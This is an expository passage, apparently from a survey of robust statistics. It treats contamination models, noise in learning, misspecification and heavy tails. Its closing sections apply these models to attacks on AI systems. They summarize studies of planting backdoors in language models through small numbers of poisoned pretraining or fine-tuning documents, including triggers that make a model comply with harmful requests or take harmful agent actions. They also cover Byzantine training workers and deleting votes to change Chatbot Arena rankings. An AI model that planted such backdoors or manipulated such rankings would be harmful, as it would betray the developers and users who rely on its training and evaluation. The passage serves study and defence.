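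The mean-shift model restricts outliers to normal distributions with the same covariance as the clean data, but lets the adversary choose each outlier's mean. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) gives an algorithm that estimates μ to any accuracy α, which is impossible under Huber contamination. The algorithm needs about d/α² + 2^(C/α²) samples for some constant C, and runs in time polynomial in d and the number of samples. The exponential term makes high accuracy unrealistic, since even with C = 1 it is about 10³⁰ at α = 0.1.

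Restricting removal also makes any accuracy possible, but reaching it can take many samples or a long running time. Under "realizable" contamination, each clean point may go missing with a probability that depends on its value but never exceeds ε. This thinning cannot make one normal distribution look like another with a different mean, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tails, so the mean can be recovered for any ε below 1. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) proves a lower bound on the trade-off between samples and running time, and gives an algorithm that nearly matches it.

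### Learning yes-or-no rules

Removal also matters when an algorithm has to learn a rule that labels examples. In malicious noise, the adversary replaces examples picked by chance, while in nasty noise it also picks which ones to replace. If running time does not matter, searching through all the candidate rules gives an error of order ε in both cases.

When ε is small, the exact limit on error is almost twice as high under nasty noise as under malicious noise. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only about a single input x, which makes up a share δ of all examples. The adversary can hide which rule is correct by making the two labels of x equally common. It can do this when δ ≤ ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise, which in effect only adds examples, and when δ ≤ 2ε under nasty noise, which replaces them. These thresholds are the same for any two distributions at distance δ. An algorithm that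 always gives the same answer for x is then wrong under one of the two rules, with error δ.

When ε is 10%, the lowest error an algorithm can guarantee is therefore 11% for malicious noise and 20% for nasty noise. These limits apply to deterministic predictions, and an algorithm that sometimes guesses at random can do better. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found that, for efficient algorithms, how the two kinds of noise compare depends on whether the algorithm must work for every input distribution or only for one fixed in advance.

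If the algorithm must work for every distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder. Suppose an efficient algorithm has an error of at most γ under malicious noise. Removing a fraction ε of the examples changes the distribution of inputs, but the labels on the remaining examples are still correct, and the algorithm has to cope with the new distribution anyway. Its error on what remains is at most γ. Even if it gets every removed input wrong, its error on the original distribution is at most

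(1 − ε)γ + ε.

This handles an adversary who has not seen the sample. The subsampling theorem of Blanc and Valiant extends the result to one who has, with a final error at most 1.01 times the bound above. Substituting the malicious-noise limit γ = ε/(1 − ε) gives 2ε, the limit for nasty noise, apart from the factor of 1.01.

The theorem also transfers older results from malicious noise to nasty noise. For example, any efficient algorithm that learns from m clean examples can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. Without the conversion, the obvious guarantee covers only rates well below 1/m, at which the sample probably contains no corrupt examples.

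If the distribution of inputs is fixed, nasty noise can be much harder for efficient algorithms to handle than malicious noise. This is true if one-way functions exist, as much of cryptography assumes. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, for any number r, however large, there is a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate ε, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate ε/r.

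Each rule in this class contains a secret key. For some inputs, the labels form a long codeword, with each bit repeated many times, and the codeword narrows the key to a small number of possibilities. For all other inputs, the labels look random to anyone without the key. The codewords consist mostly of zeros. A nasty adversary can change the few ones to zeros, which makes every codeword look the same, so the labels no longer reveal the key.

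A malicious adversary cannot choose to delete the examples that show a one. It can only add examples that show a zero for the same bit, and the contradiction reveals the tampering, so the algorithm treats the bit as missing instead of zero. Blanc, Huang and colleagues use a code for which an algorithm can produce a short list of possible codewords even when many bits are missing. The algorithm then tests the corresponding keys on the other inputs and keeps the one that predicts their labels. This relies on the fixed distribution, because a distribution that never produced the inputs spelling out the codeword would make the class unlearnable even without noise.

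Many learning algorithms ignore contradictory pairs, so adding the same input once with each label does not change their output. Some, for example, use only averages of g(x)·y, where y is a label of +1 or −1, and a contradictory pair contributes zero. If an algorithm of this kind efficiently tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, then an efficient algorithm exists for nasty noise at any rate below ε/2, so the gap is at most a factor of two. This holds because a malicious adversary can imitate one replacement with two additions. It adds a copy of the genuine example with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and then adds the forgery.

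If one-way functions exist, the factor of two is the best possible. Blanc, Huang and colleagues describe the class they use to prove their larger separation as artificial. They leave open whether using contradictory examples ever helps with a natural class.

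## Contamination as a wrong model rather than an attack

Most imperfect datasets have no adversary behind them. The analyst assumes that the data come from some family of distributions, such as the normal ones, but the true distribution P lies slightly outside it. Statisticians call this model misspecification. Ben-David and colleagues remark that real data are rarely exactly normal, so normality is only a convenient approximation. The contamination theorems still apply because they hold for any P within the stated distance of the family.

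### The same models without an adversary

Huber contamination can describe a small subpopulation that doesn't belong in the data. If a hospital studies the birth weights of single babies, but each record has a 2% chance of belonging to a twin, the data come from 0.98D + 0.02E, where D is the distribution of single babies' weights and E is the distribution of twins' weights. No adversary chose E, and it may differ only mildly from D.

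Total variation contamination covers any small discrepancy between P and the assumed D, such as a slight skew or a missing tail. For example, a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 2% larger than the analyst assumed is about 1% away in total variation. The formula D − εL + εE still holds, but L and E just describe where one density exceeds the other and need not correspond to any identifiable group of records.

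Strong contamination also allows some dependence between data points, as long as it involves only a few of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patient records are duplicates because a clerk entered the most memorable cases twice. The records are no longer independent, but replacing the ten copies with fresh records would give an independent sample, so the model covers this dataset at ε = 1%. The model does not cover dependence that affects every point. If the same faulty scale weighed all the patients, replacing a few records would not repair the data.

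### Fitting the nearest member of the family

Learning theorists call this problem agnostic learning. The analyst assumes nothing about P and looks for a distribution that is almost as close to P as the closest member of the family is. As Ben-David and colleagues note, this is equivalent to learning from contaminated data, because if P is at distance ε from the family, it is a contaminated version of one of the family's members.

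A natural approach, called minimum-distance estimation, is to choose the member of the family nearest to P. David Donoho and Richard Liu proved a general guarantee for it in 1988, and *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2019) restates and extends their result. Suppose the analyst has unlimited data and so knows P exactly. Let D be a member within ε of P, and let Q be the nearest member. Q is also within ε of P, so by the triangle inequality Q and D are at most 2ε apart. The error in the mean is therefore at most the largest difference in means between two members of the family within 2ε of each other. This bound depends on the family and ε, but not on P.

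For normal distributions with variance 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 0.050, twice the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee. The analyst can use the method without knowing ε, and can use the same Q to estimate the mean, the median or any other property of D.

The empirical distribution of a sample of n points puts all of its probability on those points, to which any continuous distribution gives probability zero. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1, however large n is, so every normal distribution is equally far from the data.

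Yannis Yatracos solved this in 1985 by comparing distributions only on certain events. For each pair of candidates, the event is the set of values where the first has the higher density. The two candidates' probabilities for that set differ by exactly their total variation distance. Yatracos's estimator compares each candidate's probabilities for all these sets with the shares of the data that fall in them, and picks the candidate whose largest difference is smallest.

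Suppose that the list of candidates is finite and the best one, Q*, is at distance r from P. Let Δ be the largest sampling error in the observed shares. The worst mismatch between Q* and the data is at most r + Δ, and the chosen candidate's is no larger. The two candidates can therefore differ by at most 2r + 2Δ on any of the sets. One of these sets shows their full total variation distance, so that distance is at most 2r + 2Δ as well. Adding the distance r from Q* to P shows that the chosen candidate is within

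3r + 2Δ

of P. With N candidates, a sample size of order (log N)/α² is enough to make Δ smaller than α. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, prove that the factor of 3 is the best possible if the answer must be one of the candidates. If it may be another distribution, such as a mixture of candidates, the best factor is 2.

For normal distributions with a known variance, the densities of any two candidates cross once, so each set is everything to one side of some point. The estimator therefore picks the candidate whose cumulative probabilities stay closest to those of the data. In d dimensions, each set is everything on one side of a plane, and finding the worst mismatch means searching over all directions. Jung and Gao (2026), in *Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures*, apply the method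 to mixtures of normal distributions under Huber contamination, which they treat as a special case of misspecification. The method does not run in polynomial time, so they use it as a statistical benchmark.

### A change in the mean that no dataset reveals

These methods estimate the mean of a distribution in the family that is close to P. That mean may be very different from the mean of P itself.

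1. The analyst knows at most that P is close to D in total variation, not that they are equal.
2. Closeness in total variation, as we saw, puts no limit on the difference in means. Let P produce a draw from D with probability 1 − 1/n², and the value μ + n²Δ otherwise. P is then within 1/n² of D, but its mean is μ + Δ, where Δ can be any number.
3. A sample of n draws from P contains the distant value with probability at most n × 1/n² = 1/n. If it doesn't, the sample is just n independent draws from D.
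4. Any estimate, test or diagnostic plot therefore gives the same result under P as under D, except with probability at most 1/n.

So no analysis of the data can establish that the mean of P is near the mean of D. With n = 1,000 and Δ = 5, the distant value is 5 million above μ, and at least 99.9% of datasets of this size do not contain it.

In those 99.9% of samples, the sample mean is a good estimate of μ, but neither it nor any other statistic reliably estimates the mean of P, so the problem is not that the estimator is fragile. More data would help if P stayed the same, since a few million draws would probably include the distant value. But the same argument would apply to the larger sample if the distant value were rarer and further away.

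The analyst can avoid this conclusion by assuming more about P. If the variance of P is at most σ², a value with probability 1/n² can lie no further than about nσ from μ. It shifts the mean by at most about σ/n, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of σ/√n. But this limit on the variance has to apply to P, not just to D, and the data cannot confirm it, because a rare distant value can make the variance of P enormous without appearing in the sample. The limit has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as the range of an instrument or the terms of an insurance policy.

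### Which mean is wanted

Robust estimators are designed to estimate the mean of D. But when the unusual points are genuine, as in Hampel's example of incomes, the analyst may want the mean of P.

Suppose that 99% of a hospital's patients cost about 1,000 dollars each and 1% cost 100,000. The mean cost is about 1,990 dollars, so the hospital should budget about 19.9 million for its next 10,000 patients. A budget based on the median, which is about 1,000 dollars, would be only 10 million. The expensive patients are real, and the hospital has to pay for their care. An estimator that treats them as contamination gives a good estimate of what the other patients cost, but the hospital needs the mean over all patients.

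One reply is that the mean of P, unlike the mean of D, is often impossible to estimate. That defence is weak here, because records of 10,000 past patients would include about 100 expensive ones, and the sample mean would have a standard error of only about 100 dollars. The reply is stronger if the expensive patients are one in a million and cost a billion dollars each. They still add 1,000 dollars to the mean, but the records will almost certainly contain none of them. Both the robust estimate and the sample mean would then be far too low for budgeting, and the hospital would need outside information about rare cases.

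The robust estimate is most justified when the unusual values are mistakes. If a clerk typed two extra zeros on 1% of the bills, the data would look exactly as they do with the real expensive patients, but the right answer would be 1,000 dollars.

The choice of target matters much less when the goal is to learn a whole distribution in total variation distance. P and D are at most ε apart in this distance, so an estimate within αε of one is within (α + 1)ε of the other, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. This closeness doesn't limit how far apart their means can be.

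The mean of D may also be ambiguous when the model is merely wrong, because several members of the family may lie within ε of P and none of them is the true one. In a corrupted dataset, by contrast, D is the distribution that the clean points came from. If P is N(0, 1), for example, every normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean between −0.025 and 0.025 is within 1% of it. The analyst can adopt a convention, such as taking the nearest member, and for this family the choice makes little difference.

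It can make a large difference for broader families. If the analyst assumes only that the standard deviation is at most 10,000 dollars, the family contains both the hospital's cost distribution and one in which every patient costs 1,000 dollars. Means of 1,990 and 1,000 dollars are then both legitimate answers at ε = 1%.

### Rounding and drift

Some harmless misspecifications are very large in total variation. Suppose the data are normal with standard deviation 1 and are then rounded to two decimal places. No value moves by more than 0.005, so the mean can't either. But a value is a multiple of 0.01 with probability 1 after rounding and probability 0 before, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. Under the contamination model, taken literally, every point could then be an outlier, and there is no guarantee on the error.

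Total variation measures how often values differ, not by how much, so it is large when every value changes by 0.005 and negligible when one value in a million changes by 5 million.

Many robust estimators still work on rounded data. Rounding moves the median by at most 0.005. Yatracos's estimator of a normal mean depends only on the probabilities of lying above or below each point, and rounding changes these by at most about 0.002. Zhu and colleagues show that the guarantee for estimators of this kind holds for any corruption that changes the relevant probabilities by at most ε. Rounding therefore harms Yatracos's estimator no more than about 0.2% contamination would.

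Slight errors in every point can produce a small or large total variation distance, depending on how they compare with the spread of the data. Adding 0.1σ to every value of a one-dimensional normal distribution gives a distance of only 0.04. But if N(μ, I) has 10,000 dimensions and every coordinate is off by 0.1, the mean moves by 10 and the distance is almost 1. Drift can produce a large distance even in one dimension. If a thermometer's random error is 0.01 degrees and its readings drift upwards by half a degree over a day, the evening readings of a constant temperature will not overlap with the morning ones.

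### Small shifts and outliers together

The Wasserstein distance measures misspecification of this kind better. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so it has the same units as the data. If it is at most ρ, the means differ by at most ρ. Other quantities can change much more. Moving one value in 10,000 by 100 units changes the mean by only 0.01, but it can add 1 to the variance.

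A real dataset may contain small errors in every point and large errors in a few. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) models both with an adversary who can replace a fraction ε of the points arbitrarily and move the others by an average distance of at most ρ. When the variance in every direction is at most 1, the paper's algorithm estimates the mean with an error of order √ε + ρ, plus sampling error.

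*Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) allows larger shifts, such as those from sensors that are each miscalibrated in a different way. It limits the average shift along each direction instead of the total distance each point moves. In 10,000 dimensions, independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in every coordinate moves each point by about 10 units, but by only about 0.08 on average along any given direction. In the earlier model ρ must therefore be about 10, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless, while here it can be about 0.08.

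Some error of order ρ is unavoidable, because the adversary can shift every point by ρ in the same direction. The question is whether a fast algorithm can achieve error of that order when there are outliers too. This could be difficult for the filters described earlier, because shifts that are small on average can add a lot of variance. For example, an adversary with ρ = 0.1 can move one inlier in a thousand by 100 units in one direction, which raises the variance in that direction by about 10.

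A rough calculation shows why filters still work. If the inliers move by ρ on average, at most a fraction ε of them can move further than ρ/ε, and we can count those as extra outliers. The shifts of the rest average at most ρ and never exceed ρ/ε, so their average square is at most ρ²/ε. A filter that leaves an excess variance of λ has an error of order √(ελ), so λ = ρ²/ε gives an error of order ρ. A full proof also has to handle shifts that are correlated with the points' own deviations from the mean.

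Pittas and Pensia prove that a whole class of existing algorithms, including filters, works under their model after a change to a single parameter. For thin-tailed data with identity covariance, the error is of order

ε√log(1/ε) + ρ + √(d/n).

The new result shows that small shifts in such data add only their own unavoidable error, ρ, although Nietert and colleagues had suspected that no polynomial-time algorithm could achieve the best dependence on ε once shifts were allowed. An analyst can therefore use the same algorithm without knowing whether the data contain small shifts.

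### Heavy tails without corruption

Extreme values can also come from D itself. In the heavy-tailed model, the data are unaltered independent draws from D, and the analyst knows only that a few moments, such as the variance, are finite. The goal is to estimate the mean of D, including the contribution of its extreme values.

The sample mean works well on average here, since its typical error is still σ/√n in one dimension, but it does badly when the analyst wants to be almost certain of a small error. An error bound that holds with probability 1 − τ has to be of order σ/√(nτ), compared with σ√(log(1/τ)/n) for normal data. With 10,000 points and τ = 0.1%, these bounds are about 0.32σ and 0.026σ, ignoring constants. The 1/n² example shows why the first bound is so much larger. If the variance is limited to about σ², the distant value can lie at nσ. About one in n samples of size n contains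 that value, which moves the sample mean by σ.

A suitable trimmed mean achieves the smaller error for any distribution with finite variance; the proof is an exercise in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*. Trimming helps with both heavy tails and adversarial corruption, but Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2025) prove in *Heavy-tailed Estimation is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* that corruption is the harder problem.

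Their first theorem applies to any estimation task with independent data. If a deterministic estimator is accurate with probability at least 90% even after an adversary changes a fraction ε of the sample, then its probability of being inaccurate on clean data shrinks exponentially in n for fixed ε.

To see why, call a dataset good if the estimator is accurate on it however the adversary corrupts it. At least 90% of clean samples are good. The estimator is also accurate on every dataset that differs from a good one in at most εn points, because the adversary could have produced that dataset. When the draws are independent, almost every sample is this close to a good one. For n = 10,000 and ε = 5%, the probability of an exception is below 10⁻¹⁹ by a standard inequality. The estimator must not use randomness, because one whose random choices make it fail 5% of the time would fail just as often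 on clean data.

The best error rates of the two problems also match. For data with finite variance, contamination adds an error of order σ√ε, and requiring a failure probability of τ adds σ√(log(1/τ)/n). The two terms are equal when τ = e^(−εn), so tolerating k = εn corrupted points adds about as much error as reducing the failure probability to e^(−k).

An estimator that handles heavy-tailed data may not handle contamination, even when estimating a mean. Cherapanamjeri and Lee construct one that is optimal for heavy-tailed data but fails on corrupted data. Cleaning the data first would not help much, because the cleaning step would have to remove almost all the outliers, or leave only those that barely affect the mean and variance, and by then it would have solved most of the estimation problem. An analyst with heavy-tailed data can safely use a deterministic estimator designed for strong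 contamination, but a guarantee for heavy tails alone does not protect against typing errors.

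## Which contamination model fits attacks on training data

Data poisoning involves a real adversary, whose powers depend on their access to the data. Someone who posts text on the web can do different things from someone who takes part in training or can have records deleted.

### What each attacker sees, adds and removes

Language models learn mostly from text crawled from the public web, and anyone can add to that text by publishing a page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can also add text on a large scale through public discussion pages on other people's sites. It also estimates how much of this text survives crawling and filtering, since only the surviving text counts towards ε.

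An attacker who publishes web pages for a crawler to collect cannot delete other people's pages and does not see the final dataset, so Huber contamination with a fixed number of outliers is a good approximation. If the dataset has a fixed size, the added text displaces clean text more or less at random, as in Huber's model. But much of the web is public, so the attacker can read many of the pages that the crawler will collect and therefore has some of the knowledge of an adaptive add-only adversary. Someone who edits an online encyclopedia can delete sentences as well as add them, so total variation contamination is the appropriate model for that attack.

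Attackers inside a distributed training system can see much more. In the setting of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine workers know every other worker's vector and the server's rule for combining them, and they can coordinate. Even one such worker can set the average to any value. The adaptive add-only model fits this setting exactly. The setting is close to strong contamination, but the attackers cannot choose which honest vectors to replace. They would have the full power of the strong model only if they could read all the vectors before deciding which workers to take over.

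*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that training can tolerate any number f of Byzantine workers below half of the total n if the server replaces averaging with a robust rule. The distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest vectors must be at most λ times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. No rule can achieve a λ below f/(n − f).

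Suppose 6 of 20 workers are Byzantine, and 14 workers send the number 0 while 6 send 1. The 14 may be the honest ones, and since they agree exactly, the rule must return 0. But the honest workers may instead be the 6 who sent 1 and 8 of the others, whose average is 6/14 ≈ 0.43, so the rule would be off by that amount. This error equals ε/(1 − ε), where ε is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine, and it matches the earlier threshold for an adversary who can only add points. Farhadkhani and colleagues reduce the damage by having each honest worker send a running average of its recent gradients. This brings the honest vectors closer together, which limits how far the attackers can shift the result.

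An attacker who can only get records deleted, for example by reporting them as spam, fits the subtractive model. The adaptive version applies if the attacker can read the records before choosing which ones to target.

| Attacker's position | Sees | Adds | Removes | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes web pages | Some public pages | Documents | Nothing | Huber, with a fixed number of outliers |
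| Takes part in distributed training | Up to all the other updates | Its own workers' updates | Nothing | Adaptive add-only |
| Can have records deleted | The records it can look up | Nothing | Chosen records | Subtractive |
| Can edit the stored dataset | Everything | Anything | Chosen records | Strong |

### A fixed number of documents

All these models let the adversary control a fixed fraction ε of the data. But an outsider who writes documents can add only a fixed number k, so ε = k/n falls as the dataset grows. The error of a robust estimate such as the median is of order 1/√n + ε, so in a large enough dataset the corruption adds less error than sampling does. Ignoring constants, 250 corrupt values among 10,000 add 0.025 to a sampling error of 0.01, while 250 among a million add only 0.00025 to a sampling error of 0.001.

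Language models do not become safer in this way, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The study tested a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

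They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The usual amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models at each of these counts, for a total of 72 models.

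The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicates noticeably degraded text, and in the successful attacks the rise exceeded 200.

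The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. There, the backdoor made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor's success.

The study covers only a few simple behaviours, and its largest model is much smaller than today's leading ones. It also does not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

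### Why the theorems still hold

The theorems about means concern a quantity that depends on every data point. A backdoor attacker wants to change only the model's response to one phrase that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so nearly all the training documents with that phrase come from the attacker. Among those documents, ε is therefore close to 1, well above the limit of one half. Adding clean text lowers the attacker's share of them only if some of that text contains the phrase.

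A small total variation distance allows this. If an event has a probability below ε, everything that happens within it can change completely.

A network also differs from a mean, which is just a list of d numbers. A network with billions of parameters can learn a separate response to a rare phrase and keep its other behaviour. Ordinary training is not a robust estimator, so the guarantees would not cover it anyway. None of this explains why the threshold fell between 100 and 250 documents, which must depend on how networks learn.

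When the attacker wants to make the model worse overall, the poisoned fraction ε matters again. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) writes the poisoned data as Huber's mixture and measures the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. In the paper's training runs, the rise is roughly proportional to ε^a, where a is not a whole number and depends on the model's size and the length of training.

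The fractional exponent is surprising because a simple argument gives a = 2. If the training objective depends smoothly on ε, poisoning moves the model's parameters by an amount of order ε. The clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, so it rises only by order ε². Halder and colleagues get other exponents from a regression problem where a clean value exceeds t with probability t^(−q) and the algorithm cuts off large values. A higher cutoff keeps more of the information in rare clean values but lets the poison do more harm. With ample data, the best compromise gives a loss of order ε^(2 − 2/q), which is the square of ε^(1 − 1/q), the best error for a mean when the q-th moment is bounded. If the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the data, the loss is of order ε^(q/(q + 2)) instead.

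For q = 3 and ε = 1%, these losses are about 0.002 and 0.06, ignoring constants. At the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' work, the larger loss is only about 0.0003. Corrupting that small a fraction of the data can plant a backdoor while hardly changing the model's average performance. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that their regression results extend to real language models.

### When the number of documents is not enough

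Attacks with harder goals seem to need more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied a backdoor that makes a software agent take a harmful action and that has to survive all later training. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, and an attack counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the action. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the success rate in the easier of two settings rose from 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 93% for one with 4 billion. In the harder setting, cutting the poison from 0.1% of the data to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, lowered the larger model's success rate from 20% to 1.4%.

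Those 2,500 documents are ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, so the number needed is not the same for every attack. But the experiment with 2,500 documents used only one dataset size, so it doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction mattered. The fraction did matter in a fine-tuning attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), where 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 among 10,000.

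Adding clean data can make a poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The network then misread 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, correctly labeled and without the patch, that rate rose to 60.5%.

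In the poisoned images, the patch always appears together with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network cannot tell which of the two calls for the label 7. The clean images show that it is the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. With unlimited clean data of the same kind as the poison, a model learns a share

1/(1 + c/k)

of the attacker's intended behaviour, where k is the number of poisoned examples and c measures how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the trigger. For c = 1,500, a value they chose for illustration, the share is 77% with 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% with 500. The number of poisoned examples sets the ceiling, and clean data brings the model closer to it.

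In contamination theory, a smaller ε never increases the worst-case error, because it only reduces the adversary's options. But a particular set of poisoned examples, which may not be the worst possible, can still do more harm as its share of the data falls, so testing suspicious data on its own can miss the danger.

### Removing votes from a ranking

People also influence AI development through votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user reads two language models' answers to the same question and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each language model i has a score θᵢ and beats model j with probability

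1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The scores are the values that make the observed votes most probable. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. They adapted a method that Broderick and colleagues used on economic studies. The method ends by recomputing the result, which confirms every change they report, but it may miss smaller sets of votes that would also work.

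| Ranking, from human votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both of the votes removed from Chatbot Arena, a model ranked below 40th beat one of the top two models. Such upsets have the most influence because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a defeat lowers the loser's score in proportion to the probability that the loser would have won. This probability is one half against an equal opponent and close to 1 against a very weak one.

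A single vote therefore has limited influence, unlike an extreme value in a mean. The leader changed because the top two scores were almost equal, and a ranking depends only on which is higher. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. A wider gap between its top two models would also make it more robust.

This result matters even if nobody attacks the site, because it shows that the votes barely distinguished the top two models. An attacker who could get chosen votes discarded as fraudulent would be an adaptive remove-only adversary, and two deletions would have been enough. Adding votes can also work. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings.

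### Sources with different corruption rates

A single ε also treats all the data as equally suspect, although a developer may trust an edited reference work more than anonymous comments. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) gives each data point i its own probability λᵢ of being an outlier. Which points are corrupted is random, but the adversary may see all the clean points before choosing the outliers' values. The analyst has to know the rates to within a constant factor, and might estimate them from each source's past record.

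Let N(t) be the number of points whose corruption rate is at most t. For a normal mean in d dimensions with identity covariance, Chaudhuri and colleagues achieve a squared error of order

d/N(t) + t²

by discarding every point with a rate above t and applying the Tukey median to the rest. The analyst chooses the t that makes this sum smallest.

Suppose 10,000 points have a corruption rate of 1% and another 990,000 have a rate of 20%. In one dimension, ignoring constant factors, the error is about 0.2 with all the data and 0.014 with the cleaner points alone, so it is better to discard the other 99% of the data. In 1,000 dimensions, there are too few cleaner points, and using them alone gives an error of about 0.32, so it is better to use all the data.

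In one dimension, no method improves on this threshold by more than a constant factor. In d dimensions, the proven lower limit on the squared error is smaller by a factor of √d, so a better method may exist. Discarding the noisier data is not always best. Earlier work combined a few trusted points with a large, mostly corrupt dataset and achieved errors that do not grow with d, whereas the threshold formula does.

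The result means that a large source with a high corruption rate can do more harm than good if the algorithm treats it like the other sources. But an attacker who knows which sources the developer trusts can target them, and those sources' past records would then understate the risk. A low corruption rate also gives little protection against backdoors. A source with a million documents and a corruption rate of 0.1% could contain 1,000 poisoned documents, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed.
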